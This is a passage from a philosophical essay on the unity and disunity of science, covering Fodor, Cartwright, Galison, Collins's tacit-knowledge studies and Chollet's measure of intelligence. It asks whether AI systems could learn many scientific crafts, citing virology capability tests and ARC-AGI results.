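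The fingernail problem also has a solution that keeps completeness. If this particular intention *is* a particular event in Dupré's brain, then the intention moved the electron because the brain event did.

### Fodor on the special sciences

Jerry Fodor had already taken that way out in *Special Sciences* (1974), whose subtitle reversed Oppenheim and Putnam's title by making the *dis*unity of science the working hypothesis. The special sciences are all the sciences except basic physics. Fodor relied on the distinction between types and tokens, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. One person's purchase of a loaf is a token of the type "purchase". Fodor held that every token event in economics or psychology is a physical event that falls under physical laws, but he denied that every economic or psychological type matches a physical type.

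His example was Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. When a government makes full-weight and debased coins count for the same amount, people spend the debased ones and hoard the others. But money can be silver, strings of shell beads or signatures on cheques, and these have nothing of interest to a physicist in common. Suppose an economic law says that events of type S lead to events of type T. The best physical translations would be

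S = P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …

T = Q₁ or Q₂ or Q₃ or …

Physical laws may link each P to one of the Qs. But Fodor didn't think that "anything that is P₁ or P₂ or P₃ and so on leads to something that is Q₁ or Q₂ or Q₃ and so on" was itself a law of physics, because the lists are open-ended and the items on each have little in common physically. The economists' law can therefore be true without following from any one law of physics. It can also have exceptions, since a few of the Ps may lead to something other than a Q.

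Jaegwon Kim objected that if the Ps have nothing in common, it is a mystery why they behave alike enough to support a law. This is not hard to explain for money, because people agree to treat all these things alike. The objection is harder to answer for pain, which Fodor's allies thought could occur in creatures with very different nervous systems.

The disunity Fodor defends is much milder than Dupré's. Fodor could grant that someone who knew the state of every particle and had unlimited time could predict every purchase in an economy, and would miss only Gresham's law. Dupré doubts that there is a complete physical story to know, and Cartwright doubts that the laws of physics apply to every event.

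### Cartwright's machines

Cartwright begins where most people feel surest that laws rule, with the planets. Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton explained this with two masses, M and m, at a distance r from each other, and a force between them of

F = GMm/r²

where G is a constant. He showed that an elliptical orbit requires a force of this form and that such a force can produce the ellipse. Cartwright's *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*, draws attention to what else the derivation needs. There must be no third body heavy enough to matter, and nothing else that disturbs the motion. Since the other planets do pull on Mars, its real orbit is not quite an ellipse. Kepler's third law, the one that BACON found, requires the planet's own mass to be negligible as well. The ratio D³/P² is really proportional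 to M + m, and because Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, its ratio is about 0.1 per cent too high.

Nancy Cartwright calls an arrangement of parts that makes a law hold a nomological machine, from the Greek *nomos*, law. It behaves regularly when run repeatedly because the arrangement is fixed enough, the parts have stable enough capacities, and the surroundings are stable enough. The solar system is a natural example. People build most of the others, such as batteries and laboratory experiments, and go to great trouble to shield them from interference.

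On this view, capacities are basic and regularities come from them. Newton's formula gives the strength of one body's capacity to attract another, but how the bodies move also depends on what else is acting on them. The same capacity can therefore be at work in an orbit, a tide and a falling stone.

Cartwright finds models of the same form in economics. A higher price draws out more goods and puts off more buyers, so economists write one equation for the quantity supplied and another for the quantity demanded:

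supply = αp + μ, with α above zero

demand = βp + ν, with β below zero

When the two quantities are equal, the price must be (ν − μ)/(α − β). The price here has two capacities, just as two forces may act on a planet. Physicists combine the forces by adding them as vectors, whereas economists combine the capacities by requiring both equations to hold at once.

Her case for the patchwork rests largely on what experiments can support. She writes in her *Introduction* to a symposium on the book that experimenters work very hard to exclude any influence they don't know how to model. Their results therefore support only a law that holds as long as nothing happens that the theory's concepts can't represent. With this condition, F = ma becomes the claim that a body's mass times its acceleration equals the force on it, as long as nothing affects its motion except things that can be correctly represented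 as forces.

Cartwright argues in *Against 'The System'* that this condition excludes a great deal. Nobody can use F = ma without an expression for F, and physicists accept such expressions only for particular arrangements, such as two masses or two electric charges a certain distance apart. If someone invents a force to fit a motion, a successful prediction doesn't count in the theory's favour.

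Neurath had supplied the test case, a thousand-dollar bill that the wind sweeps across St Stephen's Square in Vienna. Mechanics has an expression for the Earth's pull on the bill, but no adequate model of what the wind does to it. A modern dollar bill weighs one gram and has an area of about 100 square centimetres, so even a breeze of little more than one metre a second, striking it face on, pushes it about as hard as gravity pulls it. Most physicists would say that there is some exact total force on the bill at every moment, however hard it is to calculate. Cartwright replies that they are expressing faith in a model that nobody has.

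Engineers have a formula for the force of wind on an object, but it contains a coefficient that they usually measure by holding the object still in a wind tunnel, which is a good example of a nomological machine. In 2004 Umberto Pesavento and Jane Wang solved the equations of fluid flow for a falling plate that tumbles as paper does. Their plate was two-dimensional and fell through still air, so their solution doesn't predict the path of Neurath's bill in the wind. But physicists can now model more of the bill's behaviour than they could in Neurath's day, as someone who believes in universal laws would expect. Cartwright doesn't accept this kind of evidence. She says that there have been striking extensions of theories into new areas and "hosts and hosts of failures", and that neither the successes nor the failures are a good guide to whether the next attempt will work.

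The philosopher Lawrence Sklar objected that we should judge how far our best theories reach by their own content, and that the fundamental ones are meant to apply to everything. Cartwright answers with quantum mechanics. Its rule for combining systems is conditional: if two systems are in particular quantum states, then the pair is in a particular joint state. Willis Lamb, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the hydrogen atom, held that systems have quantum states only when someone, or nature, has prepared them. If he was right, the theory doesn't apply to everything. Many physicists would disagree with Lamb, and Cartwright doesn't claim to know whether he was right. She advises against betting on a single system of laws where anything depends on it, and adds that if she had to bet, she would bet against it.

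### Patchy science in a unified world

In *Dappled Science in a Unified World* (2017), Michael Strevens accepts Cartwright's description of science as a mosaic of narrow theories that mostly don't connect, but argues that this is no evidence that the world itself is a patchwork. He thinks that even if initial conditions and fundamental laws determined everything that ever happened, scientists would end up with the same mosaic and would still have it when they finished their inquiries.

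The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows how nomological machines can exist in a world with one exceptionless law. It is played on a grid of square cells, and a single rule determines every change. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which moves one square diagonally every four steps. A larger arrangement, the glider gun, produces a new glider every thirty steps. "The gun fires every thirty steps" is the sort of law Cartwright describes, because it holds only as long as nothing collides with the gun. The study of this world could never be completed, because mathematicians have proved that no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

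Cartwright takes her answer to this sort of argument from David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. Someone already certain that the world has a perfect maker can think of reasons for its flaws, but nobody would infer a perfect maker from a flawed world. In the same way, someone with independent grounds for being sure that laws are universal could explain why science is patchy, but anyone who has to go by appearances should bet that the world is a patchwork.

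But the Game of Life would also look patchy to anyone inside it, and an inhabitant who went by appearances would wrongly conclude that it had no universal laws. If science would be equally patchy in a patchwork world and in one with universal laws, then by Bayes' rule its patchiness doesn't change the odds between them. Strevens finds the main support for Cartwright's view in her point that we have direct evidence for local laws and only indirect evidence for universal ones. That is a reason to be more confident of the local laws, but not much of a reason to think the universal ones are false.

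Stéphanie Ruphy (2005), in *Why metaphysical abstinence should prevail in the debate on reductionism*, argues that Fodor, Dupré and Philip Kitcher all claim more than they establish. In her view, they can show that scientists are currently unable to reduce one science to another, but they need metaphysical assumptions to show that this will always be so. She also charges Dupré and Cartwright with bringing these assumptions in from outside scientific practice.

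Dupré could accept the criticism, since he said from the start that evidence about practice would not settle the matter. But he also wants to change how scientists work, and Ruphy thinks metaphysics mixes badly with such advice. An economist whose model predicts badly has a reason to replace it whether or not physics is complete. According to Massimi's review, *Stéphanie Ruphy, 'Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered'*, Ruphy argues in a later book that one can be a pluralist about the sciences without believing the world is disordered or dappled.

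### From many patches to many skills

Suppose Dupré and Cartwright are right about the world anyway. Each patch then has its own laws, or none, and scientists need a separate body of knowledge for each. To conclude that research takes many separate abilities, we must also assume that learning to do research on one patch gives little or no help in learning to do it on another. This is a claim about learners, and the lack of common laws doesn't settle it, just as the lack of a common source for Hungarian and Japanese doesn't settle whether learning one helps with learning the other.

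Dupré does not assert this premise in his essay. He says he has not discussed purely methodological unity, though he thinks historians have discredited most of it, apart from "rather vague demands for empirical accountability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that no single methodology decides what counts as science, and that the sciences have only a family resemblance. *Everything Flows* (2018), which he edited with Daniel Nicholson, defends another claim about the world, that organisms are processes more than things.

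Dupré comes closest to the premise when he complains about people who copy physics. Mechanics describes billiard balls by a few quantities, such as mass and velocity, and gives general laws for their collisions. Economists similarly describe people by their incomes and preferences, and evolutionary biologists describe populations by rates of selection and reproduction. Dupré grants that this sometimes works well but thinks the influence of physics has often been pernicious. If so, a skill from one field can do harm in another. But the people in his examples carried a method into a new field easily, and lacked the judgement to see where it didn't fit.

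In *Against 'The System'*, Cartwright imagines being very gifted at applying quantum techniques to a special set of problems about superconductors. When a new phenomenon turns up in that area, she thinks she should probably take it on, because "These after all are the skills I have". The skills she describes are local, but she uses the example to show that a researcher can sensibly rely on a quantum rule without believing that it holds everywhere. She leaves open whether the same gift would help with lasers, let alone cell biology.

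Her account of models gives some reason to doubt the premise. The physicist and the economist both ask what the parts are, what each would do alone, how their effects combine and what might interfere. Someone who has learned to ask these questions about circuits can ask them about markets too, although they will have to learn a new way of combining the effects, and a good deal about markets. *The Tangle of Science* (2022), by Cartwright and four colleagues, argues that science is reliable because many pieces of work, such as concepts, measures, models and studies, support one another, and not because of any method. That makes reliable science less of an individual achievement, but one person might still learn to contribute to several such bodies of work.

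Dupré complains that belief in the unity of science lets economists, for instance, benefit from credibility that physicists earned. Cartwright observes that when lives depend on a theory, people move in "exceedingly small steps". They want claims that have worked in situations as similar as possible to the new one, and they build a prototype if they can. By that standard, a system's success in machine learning research would be good evidence that it can do more such research, but weak evidence that it can do immunology. Someone could accept this and still think the skill would quite likely carry over, as long as she tested it before relying on it.

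Defending the premise itself requires studying what scientists know how to do, and Cartwright cites people who have done this. The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists often can't write down everything they need to know to build an instrument, and Galison found that groups with different skills understand the same theory differently. If much of a scientist's skill is unwritten in this way, she can't learn the skills of another patch just by reading.

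## The case that each science is a separate practice

Watching scientists work is one way to find out how much they know that they haven't written down. From the 1970s on, several historians and sociologists did this in laboratories and archives, and mostly left open whether the world has a single order. The historian Peter Galison and the sociologists Harry Collins and Karin Knorr Cetina supplied much of the evidence for the many-practices view, which holds that people have to learn each science separately, by working in it.

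### Three kinds of physicist

Galison argues in *Trading Zone*, a chapter abridged from his book *Image and Logic* (1997), that even physics is divided into separate subcultures of theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. They have their own journals and conferences, and many universities admit graduate students as either theorists or experimenters. Particle physicists admire Enrico Fermi partly because he contributed to both theory and experiment, which only a handful of people have done since.

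The subcultures also change at different times. Quantum mechanics overturned physical theory in 1926 and 1927, while experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison compares this to a brick wall with staggered joints, which keep a crack from running right through. He thinks disunity makes physics stronger, because experimenters still have methods they trust when a theory collapses.

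But if the groups are so different, it is hard to explain how they understand each other. Galison took up Kuhn and Feyerabend's example of the word "mass" and looked at how physicists measured the mass of fast electrons in the 1900s. Max Abraham thought an electron was a rigid ball of charge that got all its mass from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved through the ether. Einstein ignored the electron's structure and started from how people measure time and length with clocks and rulers.

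To test these theories, an experimenter needed only a formula for how strongly a moving electron resists a sideways push. If β is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light and m₀ is its mass at low speed, the formulas are:

Abraham: m/m₀ = 3/(4β²) × [(1 + β²)/(2β) × ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − 1]

Lorentz and Einstein: m/m₀ = 1/√(1 − β²)

At nine-tenths of the speed of light, Abraham's formula gives 1.82 for the ratio of an electron's transverse mass to its rest mass, and the formula shared by Lorentz and Einstein gives 2.29. Walter Kaufmann bent beams of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields, and his results seemed to favour Abraham. Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of [his] Latin", meaning that he was out of ideas. Einstein doubted Kaufmann's execution, and later measurements supported him. But he never claimed that Kaufmann was measuring something else, and he designed a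 modified version of the experiment. Lorentz and Einstein agreed on what to do in the laboratory, although no experiment of this kind could have settled their disagreement about what mass is, because they had the same formula.

Galison calls a place where such local agreement happens a trading zone. Anthropologists have long known that two peoples can trade without agreeing on what the goods mean. In the Cauca valley in Colombia, some peasants secretly had a banknote baptised in place of a child, believing it would then return to its owner with other notes. The landowners who sold them eggs did not share this belief, but both sides knew the price of the eggs.

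### Schwinger among the engineers

Galison's most detailed example in the chapter is the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where physicists and engineers developed radar during the Second World War. They laid out their first room like a radar set, with places for the people working on the power supply, the microwave source, the antenna, the receiver and the screen. An electrical engineer who had recorded sound for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer shared the screen corner with a physicist from Yale.

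Julian Schwinger, a young theorist, needed a way to calculate what microwaves would do in a circuit. Radio engineers had good rules for ordinary circuits, but these failed for microwaves, because their wavelengths are about as long as the components and their energy radiates away. Schwinger could start from Maxwell's equations, which describe all electric and magnetic fields, but solving them in full at every join in a metal pipe was hopeless.

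Engineers had long calculated how a loudspeaker behaves by replacing its complicated machinery on paper with a few electrical components that would respond in the same way. Schwinger learned to do this with a join in a pipe. He described the join by a few numbers that related what went in to what came out, and he no longer needed to know the fields inside.

In 1947 Schwinger applied the same approach to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons and light interact. Physicists couldn't follow what happened at arbitrarily high energies, and they got infinite answers when they tried to calculate it. Schwinger put everything they couldn't follow into a few measured quantities, such as the electron's mass and charge, and then calculated what experimenters could observe. Physicists call this procedure renormalisation. Schwinger later said that his work on radar had led him to it. Paul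 Dirac, one of the founders of quantum theory, never accepted it.

Galison stresses that Schwinger did not become an engineer and that nobody translated the whole of one field into the other's terms. The two groups made up a simplified language that covered only what they had to do together, much as traders who share no language make up a pidgin. After the war, students could learn microwave electronics as a subject of its own, as children can grow up speaking what began as a pidgin. Theorists have also deliberately produced simplified versions of their work. In the early 1960s, James Bjorken and Sidney Drell set out to write one book on quantum field theory and ended up with two, the first for experimenters and the second for theorists. The first gives rules for calculating how particles scatter and asserts without proof that no two electrons can share a state, which the second proves. Even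 the symbol ψ stands for different things, the wave function of one particle in the first volume and an operator that creates and destroys particles in the second.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neurath had hoped for something similar on a larger scale, which he called a "universal jargon". Galison's jargons are local, and people build a new one each time. His history shows that the crafts are separate, but also that a good theorist learned an important part of another craft within about five years, mostly by sitting near people who practiced it. The theorist then used it on a problem unrelated to radar.

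### Particle physicists and molecular biologists

Physicists at least share a degree course. Knorr Cetina observed laboratories in two sciences that share much less, experimental particle physics and molecular biology, and found that the word "experiment" covers very different activities. She suggests in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* that scientific method may not be a single thing.

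Particle physicists rarely deal with the particles they study. Two large experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lasted from 1978 to 1991, but between 1987 and 1990 they took data in four periods of about four months each. The physicists spent much of the remaining time designing, building and testing their detectors, and learning how these behaved, which they called "understanding the detector". Although they had built the detectors themselves, they had to discover their faults as if they were natural objects.

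They did this because the particles they wanted were almost lost among others that looked similar. In the search for the Z particle in the early 1980s, physicists kept fewer than one event for every ten billion collisions. Later, one of the teams expected about 40 top quarks among six million candidates. Under these conditions a raw measurement means little. To find the strength of the strong nuclear force, for instance, physicists measured the ratio of W particles produced with one jet of other particles to those produced with none. They then simulated the collisions and the detector for many possible strengths of the force, and took the strength at which the simulated ratio matched the measured one.

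In early 1991 there were about 45 competing descriptions of how quarks and gluons are distributed inside a proton. The physicists Knorr Cetina studied preferred to run their calculation with all of them and report the spread of the answers as an uncertainty. She points out that biologists and sociologists with rival theories argue about them and form camps, and would never calculate an error from the disagreement.

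Molecular biologists grow cells, cut up DNA, breed mice and run samples through gels every day. When a procedure fails, they usually don't investigate why, but change something and try again until it works. Knorr Cetina calls this blind variation, after the mutations that natural selection acts on. The biologists had a good defence of it. A physicist might subtract a known fault in a detector from the results, but if a carrier molecule makes a cell produce the wrong protein, no later correction will remove the mistake, and somebody has to make a new carrier. The biologists also told one another to do experiments in person, distrusted written protocols, and travelled to laboratories where a technique worked.

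Knorr Cetina's book *Epistemic cultures* (1999) uses the comparison to challenge the idea of a unified science. But her method makes differences easier to find than similarities. She looked at each science from the viewpoint of the other because an observer can pick out differences more easily than a field's essential features. Both groups ran controls, worried about artefacts, and would have rejected a result that nobody could reproduce. They share a minimal logic of testing, but it would have been little help to a particle physicist who had to decide, on her first day in a biology laboratory, whether to study a failed reaction or run it again with more salt.

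### Styles of reasoning

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking thought that people who argue about unity tend to confuse singleness, meaning there is only one of something, with harmony, meaning different things fit together. The physicists Galison describes have a good deal of harmony but not much singleness. In *The Disunities of the Sciences* (1996), Hacking separated the belief in one world and one truth from beliefs about method, and doubted that there was a single scientific method.

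Hacking's own account of the differences cuts across fields. He took it from the historian A. C. Crombie, who listed six styles of scientific thinking in Europe since the Greeks:

- deducing results from stated axioms, as in geometry;
- using experiments to explore and to check what someone has postulated;
- building hypothetical models by analogy;
- ordering a variety of things by comparing and classifying them;
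- analysing the regularities of populations statistically;
- explaining things by how they developed, as historians of languages and species do.

In *Styles of Thinking and Historiography of Science*, Crombie described the study of styles of thinking as a kind of comparative anthropology of the intellect. Hacking turned the idea of styles into a philosophical claim. He presented "style" as a technical tool in *"Style" for Historians and Philosophers*, and in his Collège de France lectures, *Méthodes de raisonnement*, he held that a style's objects and methods are bound up with each other and with what it means to tell the truth in that style. Classifiers, for example, introduced species, genera and families, and the question whether whales and bats belong to the same class makes no sense to anyone who doesn't classify. A style therefore fixes what can count as evidence.

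The dispute about smoking is an example. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that 2 of 649 men with lung cancer in their study were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Someone who reasons about populations would see this as strong evidence that smoking and lung cancer are associated, but someone who accepts only a controlled experiment or a known mechanism as evidence of a cause would still consider it an open question whether smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies exploited this for years.

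Six styles of reasoning would be six fairly general skills, which makes them a poor argument for a separate craft in each field. Epidemiologists, geneticists and economists all reason about populations, and somebody trained in the statistical style can work in any of these fields once she knows enough about the data. The list may also be too short, because simulation seems to fit none of the six neatly. The wartime designers of nuclear weapons developed simulation for problems that were too complicated for theory and too remote for experiment, and Galison found that physicists trained in it belonged fully to neither the theorists nor the experimenters.

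### What can't be written down

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. He summed it up by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite example was cycling. A rider who leans to one side stays up by steering into a curve, and the radius of the curve must be

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ the angle of lean and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 10 degrees, that is about 14 metres. Nobody learns to ride from the formula, and most people who can ride would not recognise it. Polanyi thought that scientists' skills were often like this too. He had seen a machine for blowing light bulbs arrive in Hungary and fail for a whole year to produce a single perfect bulb, while its exact twin was working well in Germany.

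Collins tested the idea on a new type of laser. Gas lasers work when an electric discharge spreads evenly through the gas, but at all but very low pressures the discharge tends to collapse into a spark. Scientists at a Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by sending a pulse across the tube that was too short for a spark to form. They had the device working in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. Other physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure".

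In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked each of them who else was doing it, then checked the list against a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, research grant applications and citations, and found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that the knowledge had come from. He could easily tell when somebody had learned the skill, because the laser either worked or didn't.

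Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser also failed. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

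One reason, which became clear later, was the length of the wire. The current in the pulse has to rise very fast, and it rises at a rate of V/L, where V is the voltage and L is the circuit's inductance, which grows with the length of the wire. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), a physicist who had visited a working laboratory would build an awkward metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, while someone who had only a circuit diagram would put it on the bench. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the length of the wire mattered.

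The laser also worked with electrodes made less precisely than the instructions required. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found impossible. Another succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Secrecy explains part of the result. The physicists were competing, and one told Collins that he always spoke the truth but "not the whole truth". In 1974 Collins thought that the early articles served to claim priority and gave too little detail to build from, but in the 2021 interview he said the journals had contained very good information. The second version makes a stronger case for tacit knowledge, but he wrote the first much closer to the events. Collins also said the field was unusually suitable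 for illustrating his thesis because it was new, so the physicists hadn't picked up its tricks as students.

### Five reasons for not saying something

If a single sentence about the length of a wire would have helped the British physicists, their problem was not like learning to ride a bicycle. Collins later sorted out the differences in a study of sapphire crystals, which physicists wanted for detecting gravitational waves. A group in Moscow had measured how long such crystals ring when struck, and for twenty years nobody in the West could match the result. Collins (2001) distinguished five kinds of tacit knowledge:

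- **Concealed:** scientists keep their tricks to themselves, or a journal has no room for them.
- **Mismatched in salience:** visitors don't know what to ask, and their hosts don't know what the visitors need to hear.
- **Ostensive:** words won't do, but pointing or a demonstration will.
- **Unrecognised:** people do something that matters without realising that it does.
- **Uncognised:** people do something that nobody can describe, as when they speak their native language grammatically.

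The Russians hung their crystals on fine threads, which needed a trace of grease. According to an editorial in Nature, the Western researchers tried various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians would sometimes run the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. This knowledge had gone unrecognised, but anyone can now read about it. The measurement succeeded in the West after people from Glasgow and Moscow visited each other's laboratories.

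With some candour and luck, scientists could record the knowledge in at least the first four categories. A camera in Moscow would have caught the gesture with the thread, whether or not anyone there thought it important. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published films of laboratory procedures since 2006, and many instruments now log every setting automatically. But a film of the Moscow laboratory would also have shown thousands of other details, and the viewer would still have had to work out which mattered.

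Collins's work weakens the idea that a craft is closed to people who don't practise it. He spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their experiments or calculations. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions set by another specialist, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing whose they were. Seven couldn't tell which was the physicist, and the other two picked Collins. He and Robert Evans had already named this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the skill to carry it out. The questions required no mathematics and only one person was tested, but the result shows that someone can learn a great deal from conversation that isn't in the textbooks. This fluency would not have been enough to build a laser, as the failed attempts to learn from people with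 "all the particulars" suggest.

### What a text-trained model would lack

A language model learns from text, and increasingly from images and video, so we might expect it to acquire something like interactional expertise and to lack whatever nobody has recorded. It helps to assess this separately for manual skill, judgement about what is worth doing, and unpublished know-how.

A model without a body has no manual skill, but it doesn't need any for machine learning or theoretical physics. For chemistry and biology, developers can sometimes give it robots, which can get liquid into the right tube without imitating a human hand. Knorr Cetina thought that AI programs were unlikely to capture the way biologists work by feel, but she was writing about the programs of the early 1990s, which followed explicit rules. Current models learn from examples and can do many things that nobody has described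 in rules.

Scientists put more of their judgement in writing. They argue in print about which problems matter, and reviewers explain why they reject a paper. But scientists seldom publish why they dropped a project after a fortnight, so a model learns mostly from the choices that worked out. The astrobiologist Sara Walker raises a more fundamental objection in *The Death Of The Scientist*. She argues that scientists settle through debate which descriptions of the world to adopt, and that current AI refines the concepts people give it without recognising when those concepts are inadequate. She may be right about current systems, but her argument is partly about who gets a say in science, and a system could judge experiments well without having a say. How well AI systems judge research in different fields has to be tested.

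Researchers have begun to measure how much unpublished know-how models have. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about problems that arise in practical virology, many with photographs of results. They tried to choose questions whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists, answering questions in their own specialities with internet access, averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI's model o3 scored 44 per cent. So models had acquired a fair amount of know-how that experts regard as tacit, perhaps from theses, forums and the details of methods sections, or by working it out. But this was a written test, in which someone else had already noticed the problem, often photographed it, and written the question.

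In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether such help is useful in the laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do standard virology tasks with either language models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. The group with models did better at four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and developers have released much stronger models since. The result fits what Collins found about middlemen, though a novice who can't tell that a culture looks wrong can't ask a model about it.

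In December 2025 OpenAI described an experiment with the company Red Queen Bio in which the model GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA, scientists tested them in the lab and returned the results, and the model proposed more. OpenAI reported that the best version was 79 times as efficient as the original. This is one procedure in one field, reported by the company that made the model. The process closely resembles what Knorr Cetina saw molecular biologists do when a reaction failed, and it suggests that a model can make up for some missing know-how by trial and error, provided that each trial is cheap and a person or robot can run it.

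## The case that one learner can acquire many crafts

If a machine can make up for missing know-how by trial and error, it may matter less that each science is a separate craft. People who hold the one-learner view can accept nearly everything that Galison, Collins and Knorr Cetina found in laboratories. They add that newcomers learn these crafts, and that a good enough learner could learn many of them. On this view, a general scientific capability is the ability to learn sciences such as immunology and seismology, and a system could have it before learning either.

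### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire it. He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to new cases. If two systems start with similar priors and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

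Without the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks and courses of training, his formula is

intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of [difficulty / (priors + experience)]

where a task counts only if the system reaches a set level of skill at it. He measures all three quantities as shares of the information in the shortest program that would reach that level. A system that gets there with a quarter of the priors and experience therefore scores four times as high. Nobody can compute these program lengths exactly, for the same reason that nobody can run Solomonoff's scheme, so in practice Chollet relies on tests whose tasks are new to the system and to its developers.

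A person who plays chess well must have learned how, so we can infer that she could learn other things. We can't infer this about IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its engineers built it for chess. When an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, Chollet says, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's".

Developers can also make a program skilled by giving it more data. Suppose a program stores every situation it meets in a video game along with a good response, and treats each new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With enough recorded play, it will become very good at that game but no better at learning the next one. So if a person and a machine each write a good paper on machine learning, the person's paper is better evidence of what its author could learn to do in immunology, unless we know how the machine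 acquired its skill.

Chollet does not think any learner is universal. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. A learner of many sciences would have weak spots too, and a machine's might differ from ours. But the one-learner view only requires a learner whose scope includes most of the fields in which people do research.

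Chollet's own tests use abstract puzzles. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the player gets a turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, defines efficiency as the number of moves a player needs the first time it plays a game. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the human number of moves divided by the AI's, squared and capped at 100 per cent. A system that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25 per cent.

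Every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard software around it, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

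These results count against the idea that AI models can only repeat skills their developers prepared them for. But the games are small and respond immediately to every move, whereas a beginner in biology may wait months to learn that an experiment was a mistake. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of it. That is enough for the one-learner view, which does not need a complete theory of intelligence.

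### Reading every field's papers

A more direct argument for the view comes from language models. Developers train them on papers, textbooks and code from every field, using the same procedure throughout. Nobody writes in the rules of chemistry, as the programmers of DENDRAL had to. If the model can do good work in both chemistry and economics, then one learner has acquired both crafts, or at least as much of each as people have written down.

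No human could do this, if only for lack of time. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected separate bodies of literature on fish oil, blood viscosity, and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. He suggested that fish oil might help patients with the syndrome. No publication had linked the two, although the parts of his hypothesis were already in print. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, count "spanning areas of expertise no single human can command" among the things AI does best.

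Chollet's distinction weakens this argument. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 1.75 billion words in 40 years, so the models' training text amounted to roughly 6,000 such lifetimes of reading. A model that knows many crafts after that much experience is very broad, but it may not be an efficient learner.

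It is also unclear what counts as the learner. In Chollet's scheme, when researchers train a neural network to play a game, the intelligent system is the training procedure, and the finished network is only a fixed skill. By analogy, a language model would be a large collection of crafts, and its developers' training procedure would be the learner. The analogy is not quite right for current models, which can also learn a new task from what they read and do during a session, as Astra did in the games. The two kinds of learning require different evidence. Good answers in fifty established fields show that the training procedure works on fields with large literatures, but to judge how a model would do in a field that began last year, researchers have to watch a finished model learn something.

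### Specialists who coordinate

In another version of the view, a group does the learning. The philosopher Angela Potochnik (2011), in *A Neurathian Conception of the Unity of Science*, develops Neurath's idea of cooperating specialists into what she calls coordinate unity. She argues that causes cross the boundaries between fields, so evidence about almost anything is scattered across several.

Her main example is the peacock's train. Biologists commonly assume that it evolved because peahens prefer males with showy trains. Takahashi and colleagues watched a population of peafowl for several years and found that the length and elaborateness of a male's train made no difference to his mating success. They also drew on hormone specialists' findings that oestrogen controls the train and that peahens tend to ignore male plumage controlled in this way. Molecular studies of ancestry suggested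 that all peafowl once had bright tails. Together, this evidence changed the question from why males became colourful to why females became dull.

Potochnik describes three ways fields work together. They sort out which causes affect which, as in the peafowl study. They clear up differences in vocabulary, for instance when classical and molecular geneticists mean different things by "gene". They also sometimes build a joint model, though this may be impossible. For example, some models of evolution follow genes from one generation to the next while others describe only the long-run outcome, and it is hard to see how anyone would merge them.

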